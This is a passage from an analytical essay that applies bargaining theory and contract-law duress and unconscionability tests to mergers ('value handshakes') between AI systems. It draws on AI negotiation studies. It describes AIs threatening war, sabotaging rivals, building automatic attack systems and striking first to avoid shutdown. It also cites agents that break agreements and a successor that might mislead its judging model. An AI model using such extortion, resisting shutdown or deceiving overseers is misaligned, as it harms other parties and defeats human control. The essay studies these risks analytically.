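Refusals also have to be final. Suppose the first player demands $9 and, after a refusal, offers $5 each. If the second player always accepts the later offer, the first gets $9 more than half the time and $5 otherwise, averaging more than $7. To prevent that, the second player must turn down reasonable second offers too, including those from someone who has honestly changed their mind.

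Yudkowsky's method also requires a party to get its standard of fairness from somewhere else, because the method covers only how firmly to resist an unfair demand. When two hungry people split $10, $5 each is an obvious choice. The fair split is less obvious for Ada and Ben, where the CoCo and ROSE values differ by $120.

### Making threats do less damage

Another approach leaves the division unchanged and aims to make failed bargains less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, has a research agenda on it.

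One example is a surrogate goal. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to negotiate, and an extortionist threatens to destroy the company's records unless the agent pays. The company could build the agent to care as much about something worthless, such as a digital token, as it does about the records. If destroying the token is easier or less risky than destroying the records, the extortionist will threaten the token instead. The agent gives in as often as it would have before, so the extortionist loses nothing by switching. If the agent refuses and he carries out the threat, the company loses the token but keeps its records.

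*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) lists two advantages of surrogate goals over a commitment never to give in. They do not harm the other party, and the company doesn't have to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. But the extortionist has to believe that the agent cares about the token. The paper favours an agent that responds in the same way to threats against the token and threats against the records, because an extortionist might still threaten the records. The company might then regret having trained the agent to care less about them.

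A second kind of safe Pareto improvement is renegotiation. Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents deciding what values to build into a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. With renegotiation, each keeps its demand but adds a clause that applies only if the other has a similar one. Under these clauses, if they fail to agree, both will try to take over without using the doomsday device. They could go further and accept the result of a simulated war.

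Neither side has changed its demand, and the Center thinks this matters. If making conflict less harmful also encouraged higher demands, conflict would become more common, and if it lowered one side's demands, the other side could exploit that side. But the parties have to be sure that demands will stay the same. An agent that knows a failed negotiation will end in a simulation has less to fear from asking for too much. The other side might therefore join only if the agent demands what it would have demanded had the other side stayed out. Even that may not be enough, since an agent could demand 60% from everyone because it expects most of them to join, when it would have demanded only 50% if it had expected them to refuse.

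The parties may also fight over which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies agents that bargain through computer programs able to respond to each other. It proves that, under fairly strong assumptions, each agent will choose to take part, and none will end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. The assumptions are that agents commit independently, can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and do not expect those who stay out to bargain harder against those who join.

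Safe Pareto improvements resemble the parole system for prisoners of war, which made captivity less miserable without changing who had captured whom. They would not help someone whose complaint is that the other side got 80%. An extortionist still collects as much as before, and he may find extortion slightly more attractive if he used to worry about having to carry out a dangerous threat.

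## A power-weighted merger put to the tests

Contract law can help a party that got too little, unlike a safe Pareto improvement. The example below uses invented numbers, and its verdicts extend contract law's tests to merging AIs, which judges and theorists did not have in mind when they designed them.

Two AI systems, A and B, control 100 units of resources between them. Both have linear goals, meaning that each values its last unit as much as its first. If they stay at peace, A keeps 70 units and B keeps 30. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction c of the resources and the winner takes the rest. A wins with probability 0.9, so war is worth 90(1 − c) units on average to A and 10(1 − c) to B.

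A now tells B to accept a merger weighted 90–10 or face an attack. Because both goals are linear, a successor that maximised the weighted sum would devote everything to A's goal. The agreement therefore has to fix the shares, with 90 units for A's goal and 10 for B's.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 70 | 30 |
| Merger at 90–10 | 90 | 10 |
| War that destroys 20% | 72 | 8 |
| War that destroys 25% | 67.5 | 7.5 |

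A is indifferent between war and peace when 90(1 − c) = 70, where c is the share that war destroys. This gives c = 2/9, or about 22%. If war destroys 20%, A does better by fighting, so it would attack even if the two had no way to bargain. If war destroys 25%, A would rather leave B alone.

Both sides prefer the merger to war in either case, yet B ends up with a third of what it had in peace. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, explains how a bargain can have both features. A party's no-interaction baseline is what it would have without the other party, but bargaining guarantees it only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if they reached no deal. When the stronger party can do harm, the weaker party's disagreement point can fall below its baseline. The weaker party may then gladly accept a deal that avoids a fight and wastes nothing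 but leaves it with less than it would have had alone. Mohseni does not claim that the baseline is the right standard of fairness, and the legal tests have to settle whether B can insist on its 30 units.

### If B has a right to its 30 units

If both AIs accept that B owns its 30 units, an attack would be the equivalent of armed robbery, and threatening one would be improper under the Restatement whatever the terms of the deal. Causation is easy to show because the threat need only contribute substantially to the victim's decision, according to the Restatement's official commentary, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Defenses*.

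The requirement that B had no reasonable alternative causes more trouble. When war destroys 20%, B gets 10 by accepting and 8 by refusing. B would lose 22 units in a war and 20 in the merger, so on Feinberg's measure the coercive pressure is only the difference, 2, though the burden is the sum, 42. If A had demanded 75 units instead of 90, B would have got 25 by accepting, and the pressure would have been 17. A's larger demand therefore produces less pressure, and A could argue that B might as reasonably have fought. Zimmerman's minimum level of pressure has the same defect, because it also subtracts the value of refusing from the value of complying.

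A court should not accept A's argument. The alternatives that the commentary counts as reasonable include defending a lawsuit and buying the same goods elsewhere, and these protect most of what the victim had. Elhauge reads the requirement to mean only that the threatened act would leave the victim significantly worse off than before, and a fall from 30 to 8 is clearly significant.

If war destroys 25%, A would not have attacked, so B had the better alternative of refusing and keeping its 30 units. B would probably not have signed if it had known this, and A could hardly defend the merger by arguing that B should have seen through its bluff. B can therefore cancel in both cases.

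### If nobody has agreed on who owns what

If the AIs have no recognised rights, an attack is neither a crime nor a tort. A's threat is then improper only if the terms are unfair and the threat fits one of the Restatement's other descriptions, such as a threat to do something that would hurt the victim without significantly benefiting the threatener. A war that destroys 25% fits that description, since A would lose 2.5 units. If the war destroys 20%, A would gain 2 units, about 3% of what it already has, and a court could reasonably find that gain significant or insignificant. Judges usually look to a market to decide whether terms are unfair, but there is no going rate for mergers between AIs.

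The philosophers' baselines also give conflicting results. If war destroys 20%, B can expect to end up with 8 units if A makes no proposal. Refusing leaves B with the same 8 and accepting gives it 2 more, so on the predicted baseline A has made an offer. If war destroys 25%, B can expect to keep 30, so the same proposal is a threat. On the moral baseline it is a threat in both cases, provided that B ought to have 30. Nozick would use whichever baseline B prefers, here the moral one. But two AIs with no shared morality may not agree on what B ought to have.

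Zimmerman's theory avoids that question. Even when A's proposal counts as an offer, only A keeps B from a position that B could have and strongly prefers, so the offer is coercive if the pressure is high enough. B could reply that a threshold is bad if it lets A escape the charge of coercion by demanding more.

### Whether A would have attacked anyway

The credibility test and the contrived-threat test both depend on what A would do, so applying them requires no view about ownership. When war destroys 20%, A ranks the merger first, war second and peace last (90, 72, 70). Its threat of war is a credible, uncontrived warning, so the merger passes both tests. When war destroys 25%, A ranks peace above war (merger 90, peace 70, war 67.5). Its threat is then a contrived bluff, so the merger fails both tests.

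Elhauge limits his test to threats of otherwise lawful acts, so applying it here stretches it. If B has a right to its 30 units, A is threatening an unlawful act. To use the test, one has to treat starting a war as a lawful business decision, like closing an unprofitable factory, which concedes a great deal to A.

Both tests also give B no protection once A is strong enough. If A's chance of winning rises from 90% to 95%, war is worth 71.25 to A even when it destroys 25%, so A's bluff becomes a sincere warning. B has done nothing different, and its claim is no weaker. Mohseni's model suggests that power is likely to shift in this direction. It measures the damage humans can do to an AI against what the AI could produce, so the same damage matters less as the AI becomes more capable.

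Elhauge's test still does not clearly approve the 90–10 merger when war destroys 20%. A would accept anything above 72 units instead of going to war, so its insistence on the other 18 is contrived. In a dispute over changing a contract, Elhauge would hold the stronger party to the minimum it needed, which here is 72. But he thinks the test can't help when two parties are negotiating a new deal with no outside price, because each side's demand for more than its own minimum is contrived in the same sense. B, for example, would have settled for anything above 8. Whether A should get 72 or can keep 90 therefore depends on whether the 70–30 peace resembles an existing contract, which is again a question about B's rights.

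### Taking nine tenths of what peace saves

Under the Supreme Court of Canada's test in *Uber v. Heller*, a bargain is unconscionable if B was unable to protect its interests and the bargain unduly benefited A. B is in a similar position to the stranded sea captain, since it would accept almost anything better than war. It doesn't matter whether A meant to exploit this.

Since B is desperate, the judges would look at how much A has gained. Compared with peace, A has taken 20 units from B and given nothing in return. A might answer that B never owned those units and that war is the proper comparison. But the merger looks bad by that comparison too, because A takes 90% of the gain from not fighting, whatever the value of c. If war would have destroyed 20 units, for example, A gets 18 of the units saved and B gets 2.

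Dividing the savings by strength counts A's advantage twice, because its strength already gives it a far better fallback, 72 against 8. This weakens any defence by A that the split matches its strength. The split also ignores that A has more to lose from war, a point in B's favour. Of the 20 units that war would destroy, 18 would on average have been A's.

The merger therefore fails the Canadian test in both cases, and comparing it with war is enough to show this, whoever owns the disputed 20 units. The test is less helpful for choosing a replacement. An even split of the savings gives B 18 units when war destroys 20%, and judges who think B was entitled to 30 would still call that undue.

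| Test | War destroys 20% | War destroys 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement, if B has a right to 30 | Duress | Duress |
| Restatement, if nobody has rights | Probably not duress | Duress if the terms are unfair |
| Predicted baseline | Offer | Threat |
| Moral baseline, if B ought to have 30 | Threat | Threat |
| Credible threat | Enforce | Cancel if the bluff deceived B |
| Contrived threat | Enforce, perhaps only up to 72 | Cancel |
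| *Uber v. Heller* | Unconscionable | Unconscionable |

### What the bargaining rules would give each side

Tomasik sets each side's share by its chance of winning, so A gets 90 no matter how destructive the war would be. Rules that start from a disagreement point give A less.

The CoCo value gives A half the total plus half the lead A can guarantee itself. If war destroys 20%, A can guarantee a lead of 72 − 8 = 64 by attacking, so it gets 50 + 32 = 82 and B gets 18. If war destroys 25%, the lead is 60 and the split is 80–20, so A gets 10 units more than in peace from an attack it would never make. The threat of war remains profitable for A until war would destroy half of everything, at which point A's lead in war falls to 40 units, the same as its lead in peace.

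Diffractor's equilibrium fallback is what each side would actually do if the talks failed. If war destroys 20%, A attacks, the fallback is 72–8, and an even split of the 20 units saved gives 82–18. If war destroys 25%, A keeps the peace, so there are no losses to save and the result is 70–30. The result changes at the same point as it does under the contrived-threat test. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor justifies the rule by pointing out that a party who picks a fallback only to frighten the other side will regret the choice if negotiations sometimes fail. If A carried out such a threat in the 25% case, it would be left with 67.5 units instead of 70.

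| Rule | War destroys 20% | War destroys 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Power weights | 90–10 | 90–10 |
| CoCo value | 82–18 | 80–20 |
| Equilibrium fallback | 82–18 | 70–30 |
| ROSE value | 72–28 | 70–30 |

The equilibrium rule has a flaw that A can exploit. A's share jumps from 70 units just above the switching point to about 81 just below it. Weapons that reduced the destruction from 25% to 20% would raise A's share by 12 units, so A would give up as much as 12 units to develop them. In a game where each side can only attack or keep the peace, the ROSE value gives A just enough to make peace as attractive as war, so A would gain only 2 units from the same weapons.

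Even the CoCo value, which credits A for a threat it would not carry out, gives A only 82. A power-weighted merger therefore gives the stronger side more than its threats alone could justify. Anyone who defends 90–10 as realistic has to explain why B should give up most of the savings from peace when A would lose nine times as much as B if B refused.

### A commits itself to attack

Suppose that war would destroy 25%, so A does not want to fight. Before approaching B, A hands its weapons to an automatic system that it cannot switch off and that will attack if B refuses the merger. B now really will get 7.5 units if it refuses.

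The threat has become credible, so Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would have to invoke their exception for threats made credible on purpose, while Elhauge's test condemns this one directly. Elhauge criticises the economist Thomas Schelling's definition on this point because it depends on whether the speaker already had reason to act just before speaking. By then the system is running, so A's threat would count as a warning. The merger also fails the test proposed by Seidenfeld and Mungan, since A spent resources on a weapon whose only use was to take 20 units from B.

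The equilibrium fallback depends on when the analysis begins. If it begins before A builds the system, the result is 70–30. If it begins afterwards, a refusal would really lead to war, and the result is 80–20. A therefore gains 10 units if it can persuade B to take the system as given.

B can try to make the system a bad investment. A comes out ahead by building it if B gives in with probability q, where

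90q + 67.5(1 − q) > 70

which means q greater than 1/9. To deter A, B has to refuse at least eight times out of nine. Each refusal costs B only 2.5 units once the system exists, because the merger offers it so little. A more modest threat is harder to resist. If A demanded 75 units, B could give in up to a third of the time without making the threat profitable, but each refusal would cost it 17.5 units. B therefore has more trouble standing firm against a moderate extortionist than against a greedy one.

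### A weakened B first

Now suppose that war would destroy 20%, and that A's chance of winning was originally 70%. War was worth 56 to A and 24 to B, so both preferred peace. Then A secretly sabotaged B's defences, which raised its chance of winning to 90%, and proposed the merger. By then A really would have attacked. Tests that look only at the day of the proposal ignore the sabotage, and so do power weights. Under the original odds, the equilibrium fallback would have given 70–30 and the CoCo value 66–34. The CoCo value would have given A less because B could also have threatened a war, which would have cut A's lead from 40 units to 32. Under the new odds, both rules give 82–18, so A gains 12 units from the sabotage under the equilibrium fallback and 16 under the CoCo value.

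Elhauge's test can also be applied to the earlier sabotage, by asking whether A would have sabotaged B if it could not have threatened anyone afterwards. The answer depends on how much A loses by carrying out the sabotage. If A loses more than 2 units, the sabotage isn't worth doing just for the 2 units A would gain by winning a war instead of keeping the peace. If A loses less than 20, it is worth doing to obtain the merger. Between those figures, the prospect of the merger is A's only reason for the sabotage, so a rule against enforcing such mergers would prevent it.

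If the sabotage costs less than 2 units, A would have done it anyway in order to attack, so Elhauge's test approves the merger, a result few people would want. He could reply that the law should punish sabotage separately, but A and B have no law that does. Other tests do better. The Restatement treats a threat as suspect when earlier unfair dealing has made it much more effective. Shavell would refuse to enforce any bargain in which one side had engineered the other's need, but his reason is deterrence, which fails when the sabotage costs this little. Kiener and Patterson's reason still applies, because A's wrong deprives it of the standing to hold B to the deal, whether or not refusing enforcement would have stopped A.

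### Nobody threatens B

If everyone knows that A will never attack, A can't use its strength to get a 90–10 merger, because B can keep its 30 units. B will agree to 10 only if it fears something worse.

B may fear A even if A has said nothing threatening. The Restatement's commentary allows a court to infer a threat from conduct, and notes that past events often imply one, as when someone strikes a person and then asks for their signature. If A destroyed another AI last year for declining to merge, a polite invitation to B to merge may be a threat.

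The danger to B may instead have nothing to do with A. Suppose B's hardware is failing, and B will lose all but 8 of its 30 units unless A takes it in. Without a merger, A would have 70 units and B would have 8. A merger keeps the total at 100, saving 22 units, and a 90–10 split gives A 20 of them. This is not duress, since A did not cause B's trouble and threatens only to leave.

*Batsakis v. Demotsis* suggests that a court would enforce the deal. Elhauge defends that decision because nobody showed that the price was above the going rate for cash in occupied Greece, so the lender might well have kept his drachmas rather than lend them for less. He contrasts it with *Post v. Jones*, a case from the 1850s in which the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a sale. Three whaling ships had found a fourth that was stranded on rocks in the Arctic just before winter, and bought its oil for very little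 at a sham auction. The buyers would have made a good profit at the ordinary salvage rate, so their threat to leave rather than pay more was contrived. The Court also rejected their argument that the stranded ship was better off than if nobody had come.

A resembles the whalers in *Post*, because it would have gained by taking B in for far less than 20 units. The judges there could use a rate already fixed by salvage law, but no such rate exists for mergers. *Uber v. Heller* is the better guide, since its test lets a court consider A's enrichment directly. Splitting the 22 units evenly would give 81–19. If A had spent resources on being ready to rescue failing AIs, it would deserve more, for the same reason Shavell would pay professional rescuers generously.

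### Merging creates something new

So far the merger has only moved resources or prevented a loss. Value handshakes may also create resources, since one system can put each piece of matter to its best use. Suppose pooling adds 10 units, for a total of 110.

If the total is divided by power weights, A gets 99 and B gets 11. B still gets less than the 30 it has in peace, and its tenth would reach 30 only if the total were 300 units. But the extra resources make a fair deal much easier, because both sides would prefer a 75–35 split to peace. That split meets Mohseni's requirement that both sides in a mutualistic relationship must do better than they would without each other. A also prefers 75 units to the 72 it would expect from a war that destroys 20%, so B no longer has to choose between a bad merger and a war.

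In this example, such a deal is possible whenever pooling produces a gain of more than 2 units. By Elhauge's argument about contract changes, A then has no excuse for a threat, because A could offer B slightly more than 30 and keep almost 80.

The rent-seeking test handles this case badly. As Bayern reads Seidenfeld and Mungan, a demand that creates some new value isn't duress, so the 10 extra units might excuse A for taking 19 from B. A court should compare the merger with the one A could have obtained by paying for it.

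### If B refuses, does it get war?

The strongest objection to cancelling the 90–10 merger is that B chose it. B prefers 10 units to 8, and cancelling the merger seems to leave B with war.

That is wrong when war would destroy 25%. If B refuses and A has no reason to carry out its threat, B keeps 30 units. A might attack anyway to protect its reputation. It would lose only 2.5 units by attacking, and would come out ahead if the attack frightened another AI into giving up 20. But if other AIs also refuse such mergers, the reputation is worthless, so a general rule of refusing protects B better than refusing alone.

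B may not know how destructive the war would be, and so may not know whether A would carry out its threat. Suppose A would attack with probability q, and B would get 8 units if attacked and 30 if not. B's expected payoff from refusing is 8q + 30(1 − q), which is below 10 only if q is greater than 10/11, so B should turn down the merger unless it is at least 91% sure that A would attack. Elhauge thinks a threat is contrived if it overstates the odds, but is a fair warning if it states them accurately. If A had truthfully told B there was a 50% chance of an attack, B could have expected 19 units by refusing and would not have accepted 10.

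When A would certainly attack, the objection is partly right. Cancelling the merger without replacing it leaves B 2 units worse off and deters nobody, since A would attack even if no merger were available. But A prefers any share above 72 to war, so B can reject 90–10, or both sides can accept a rule in advance that excludes it, without ruling out every merger. At 73–27, A does better than in war and B gets nearly three times the 10 units A offered.

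Such a limit requires a good estimate of how a war would go. Suppose B thinks war would destroy 20% and insists on 73–27, but war would actually destroy only 15%. A then expects 76.5 from fighting, so it attacks, and B is left with 8.5 on average. If B had offered A 78 units, it would have avoided the war and kept 22.

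## What an unconscionability rule for value handshakes would need

If A and B wanted a rule against mergers like the 90–10 one, they would have to write it themselves. A judge who strikes down a contract can look up who owned what, compare the price with a market rate, and order a company that still exists to return something. Two AIs not subject to any law would need a substitute for each of these steps, and most of the substitutes would have to be in place before either AI made a threat.

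### What each side owns

Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it, so a merger between two companies' AIs would be a deal between the companies. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AIs at least as capable as people should have the rights to make contracts, hold property, and sue for torts, as corporations already do.

Salib and Goldstein aim to protect humans. An AI that expects its owner to switch it off or reprogram it has a strong reason to strike first, and the owner, knowing this, has a reason to act even sooner. Many small trades would give both sides something to lose. Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably don't need political rights. They think a bare right not to be shut down would do little, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable.

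Property and tort rights would settle much that the legal tests left open about A and B, because A's threat would then be improper whether or not A would have attacked. But such rights depend on a state stronger than both AIs. Without one, A and B would have to agree on a substitute, and the simplest is to choose a date. Whatever each side held on that date counts as its own, and nothing either side later gains by force, sabotage or threats changes that. If the date falls before A sabotaged B's defences, the sabotage does not lower what B can insist on.

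Choosing the date is difficult. If the AIs choose a date next year, each has a reason to seize as much as it can before then. A past date avoids the rush but rewards whoever had already seized the most. A list of holdings also leaves out the galaxies that neither side has reached. Forethought, writing about the United States and China, suggests that both powers could grow in proportion, preserving the balance they first agreed on. For A and B, that would mean dividing new territory 70–30 as well. This rule is easy to check, but it ties B's share of everything to B's size on one day.

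Some threats don't touch the victim's holdings. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. She could carry out the threat using only her own resources. Bob loses resources if he gives in and sees the animals suffer if he refuses, and either way he would probably prefer a world without Alice. Similarly, A could threaten to use its own 70 units to make whatever B most dislikes.

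A rule therefore also has to forbid each side from using its own resources in a given way only because the other side hates it. This is a form of Elhauge's test for contrived threats, and motive is just as hard to prove here. The clause is still worth having because, as Forethought points out, if bad outcomes count for more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value of the future.

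### Whether the weaker side understood

Most American courts look for some unfairness in how the parties reached a bargain as well as in its terms. Between two AIs, the process would most likely be unfair because one understands the deal much better than the other. Researchers have begun to measure such gaps by having stronger and weaker AI models negotiate with each other.

In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade on behalf of 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent got a $100 budget. The agents then bargained on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest public model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees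 didn't know what distinguished the runs until the end.

For the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus did the selling and $38 when Haiku did.

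The people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 11 preferred Haiku's results. These were volunteers swapping small items with colleagues, so the dollar figures may not carry over to other markets. The fairness ratings are more worrying, because participants gave them after seeing their results from all four runs. A rule that applied only when the weaker side complained would have missed nearly all of these unequal deals.

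Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated sales of real cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three older or smaller models as the weak ones. Compared with a sale between two strong agents, a weak seller facing a strong buyer took in 7% to 14% less, and a weak buyer facing a strong seller paid 1% to 2% more. Some buyers revealed their budgets when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price.

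Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and price of a delivery, in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer kept 35.2% of the gain from the deal. When the models swapped roles, the buyer kept 52.3%. The weakest tier of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although their instructions forbade it, while confidently explaining their strategy. The middle tier did so in 0.6% and the top tier in none.

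A rule couldn't just compare the two sides' general ability. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a top-tier model, kept only 27.3% of the gain when it sold to rival companies' best models, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9%. The split also depended much more on how patient each agent was told to be than on its model's tier, so an agent can get a larger share without understanding the deal any better.

Bargaining skill does not always go with power, either. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of AI negotiators, gave some models a strong position, such as a good fallback and plenty of time, and others a weak one. It reports that most of them ignored their leverage. Weak sellers still opened with extreme prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. The value handshake assumes that parties bargain exactly in line with their strength, and these models fell far short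 of that. A rule would need to check for unequal power and unequal understanding separately, since either can occur without the other.

Requiring the stronger AI to disclose what it knows might not be enough to protect the weaker one. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents described it accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers affected the result more than either side's preferences did. B might therefore receive all of A's plans and forecasts and still sign a bad merger.

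It would be better to test what B can do with the information. Forethought suggests that only people who can show that they really understand the stakes should be able to make early deals about the world after advanced AI. Before a merger, the rule could require B to predict what the successor would do in a range of situations. A successor that maximises the weighted sum of two linear goals will give B nothing if B's weight is 0.1, so the test would expose B's mistake if it expected 10 units.

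Someone other than A would have to set the questions. A failed test should also lead to help for B, because shutting B out of a deal may leave it facing a war. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two remedies that other writers have proposed for unequal agents in ordinary commerce. One is a baseline service, which for B might mean an independent negotiator. The other is a system of credentials that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability, which would not help two AIs that can bargain only with each other.

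An unconscionability rule would need to test more than whether each side understands the bargain. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the nation's wealth. Forethought notes that most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and that a small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A test of understanding would have addressed the sellers' unfamiliarity with share markets, but not the hyperinflation they were struggling through.

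### How one-sided is too one-sided

Even if B understood the deal, the rule still has to compare what the two sides got, and their utilities have no common unit. Researchers who test AI negotiators usually avoid this problem by stating everything in money. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides each side's gain by the largest joint gain available. If the buyer scores 0.3 and the seller 0.5, the agents have missed a fifth of what they could have shared. A and B have no common currency, so the rule can't make this calculation for them.

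An unconscionability rule could compare the parties' shares of resources, which are easy to observe, but this is misleading when one party's goal needs far fewer resources than the other's. Forethought imagines a future in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the smaller group every other galaxy within reach. The shares would be very unequal, yet both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

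The alternative is to measure each side's gain as a fraction of the most it could have gained:

g = (u(deal) − u(baseline)) / (u(best) − u(baseline))

Here u is the party's own utility, and "best" means the best deal for that party that leaves the other no worse off than its baseline. Rescaling B's utilities doesn't change g, so the parties don't need a common unit.

Suppose the baseline is 70–30 and merging creates 10 more units. If both goals are linear, A could get at most 80 and B at most 40, and a 75–35 split gives each of them half of its possible gain. Now suppose B's goal is complete once it has 32 units. A 78–32 split then gives B its entire possible gain and A 80% of its own. B has no grounds for complaint, even though it receives only a fifth of the new units.

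This measure gives B a reason to lie about how much it wants. If the rule equalises the two fractions, B gets about 31.7 units if it admits it needs only 32, but 35 if it claims it wants an unlimited amount. The AIs could let each other inspect their designs, but that might also reveal how much pressure would make B give in.

The formula also stops working when a merger creates nothing. The best deal for B that leaves A at 70 is then the baseline, so the fraction's denominator is zero. Any change in the shares takes something from one side, and the rule should forbid it unless that side agrees and was not threatened into agreeing. When merging does create something, the parties still have to decide how unequal the fractions may be. Any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but if they fix it in advance, the stronger side can tell whether its deal will stand, which answers one of Justice Brown's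 complaints about the Canadian test.

### Enforcing the rule without a court

States already have a duress rule for agreements among themselves. Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. Some governments wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too, but the conference that adopted the convention condemned such pressure only in a separate declaration.

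Because the treaty is void, not just voidable, the victim doesn't lose its rights by performing it for years, as it can in cases of fraud or mistake. This would suit B, which won't exist after the merger and so can't complain promptly. But the Convention provides no compulsory court for Article 52 claims. The victim can start conciliation, but the conciliators' report isn't binding. The article is still useful because the coerced state usually survives and other states can side with it, but two AIs on their own have no third party to do this.

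Contract rights for AIs would not fill this gap. Salib and Goldstein say that humans and AIs could not credibly use a contract to promise not to destroy each other, because if one side broke the promise, nobody would be left to sue. Ordinary trade might help indirectly. When war destroys 20% of the resources, A gains only 2 units by attacking. If continued trade with B were worth more than that to A, A would prefer peace, and B could safely refuse to give in to A's threat. If A's chance of winning rose to 95%, war would be worth 76 units to A, and the trade would have to be worth more than 6 for A to prefer peace.

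Trade therefore protects B only while B has something valuable to sell. Salib and Goldstein think weaker parties may have something to sell for longer than many people expect. Even an AI that is better than humans at every valuable task might leave some of the work to them, because its time is worth more on other tasks.

Forethought considers several ways great powers could hold each other to a deal. They could grow in step and punish small breaches as they happen, provided each can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on a similar idea when they limited defences against nuclear missiles, because a side that stays vulnerable has less reason to attack. B might likewise keep a way to disable part of A.

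The powers could also build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military controlled by AI systems bound to the terms. In the past, an enforcer that strong would have become the biggest prize to capture. Forethought hopes that a jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. That is a lot to assume today because, as Salib and Goldstein note, nobody knows how to reliably make AI systems pursue the goals people want.

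Current AI agents are not dependable parties to an agreement. In simulated catering contracts and similar tasks, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents did well for themselves partly by breaking agreements with cooperative partners, which they did in 16% to 90% of episodes. In one setting, only three of nine model pairings negotiated a contract that benefited both sides.

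A value handshake avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to police a successor that wants the agreed mixture of values. But nothing about the merger itself stops A from using a threat beforehand to get a better mixture. Forethought doubts whether a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be "mutually agreeable and stable". A party that is good at making threats would lose by joining, and one that joined while weak might leave once strong. Forethought also suspects that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others. If so, they could lose most of their resources to extortion, and the parties most willing to accept a rule against threats may be those least likely to make them.

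### A remedy that works in advance

B can't cancel after merging, so the rule has to protect it beforehand or build the protection into the successor.

A and B could merge gradually. Forethought suggests capping how much of their future resources people can stake on early deals, perhaps at 10%. If A and B put only a tenth of what they own into a joint system, B risks 3 units, and both original AIs are still there to compare the results with what they expected. But two separate AIs would remain, so they would still have to spend resources on bargaining and could still go to war, the two problems merging was meant to remove.

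A waiting period would give both sides time to check the successor's design, but it can also shrink the surplus they have to share. Suppose, in Forethought's model of the race between the United States and China, that one side has an 80% chance of winning. After each side receives as much as it thinks the race is worth, a deal made now leaves a surplus of about 8,400 of the 10,000 units. If everyone expects the odds a year later to be either 70% or 90%, with equal probability, the average surplus from waiting falls to about 7,700. Forethought finds that the weaker side prefers to settle early and the stronger side has reason to hold out if they divide the surplus in a fixed way. A compulsory delay could therefore hurt the weaker side, which it was meant to protect.

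A guaranteed minimum is more promising. The successor's goal could include a floor of 30 units for B's purposes, whatever the weights imply. This would keep a successor with linear goals from giving A everything. It would also limit Critch's effect, in which a party that predicts badly loses most of its influence, but that would prevent some bets both sides would have liked to make. If the total might shrink, the floor has to be a share of it. The parties also have to define in advance what counts as serving B's goal, because the successor will interpret it afterwards.

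The parties could also agree to reopen the terms. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. Forethought thinks the review clause arguably made the treaty possible. It suggests that great powers start with a deal covering only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. But the new terms may follow the balance of power at that time, and both sides may race to gain strength as the deadline approaches.

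A full merger leaves nobody to renegotiate, but the parties could write a condition into the successor beforehand. Forethought proposes letting people who make early deals choose a future AI model to decide whether the deal was poorly conceived, given what the parties could have known at the time. It thinks early deals could be open to cancellation on much broader grounds than courts accept now. Whoever judges them has to distinguish a mistake from a reasonable bet that went badly.

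A and B could build a successor that changes from a 90–10 mixture of their values to a 70–30 one if the chosen model finds that A won its share by a threat. B could benefit even if it no longer existed. If A expected the threat to be discovered, it would gain nothing by bluffing. But a successor that simply wants the 90–10 mixture has a reason to mislead the model, so A and B would have to make it value the whole conditional arrangement, including the change to 70–30 if A cheated.

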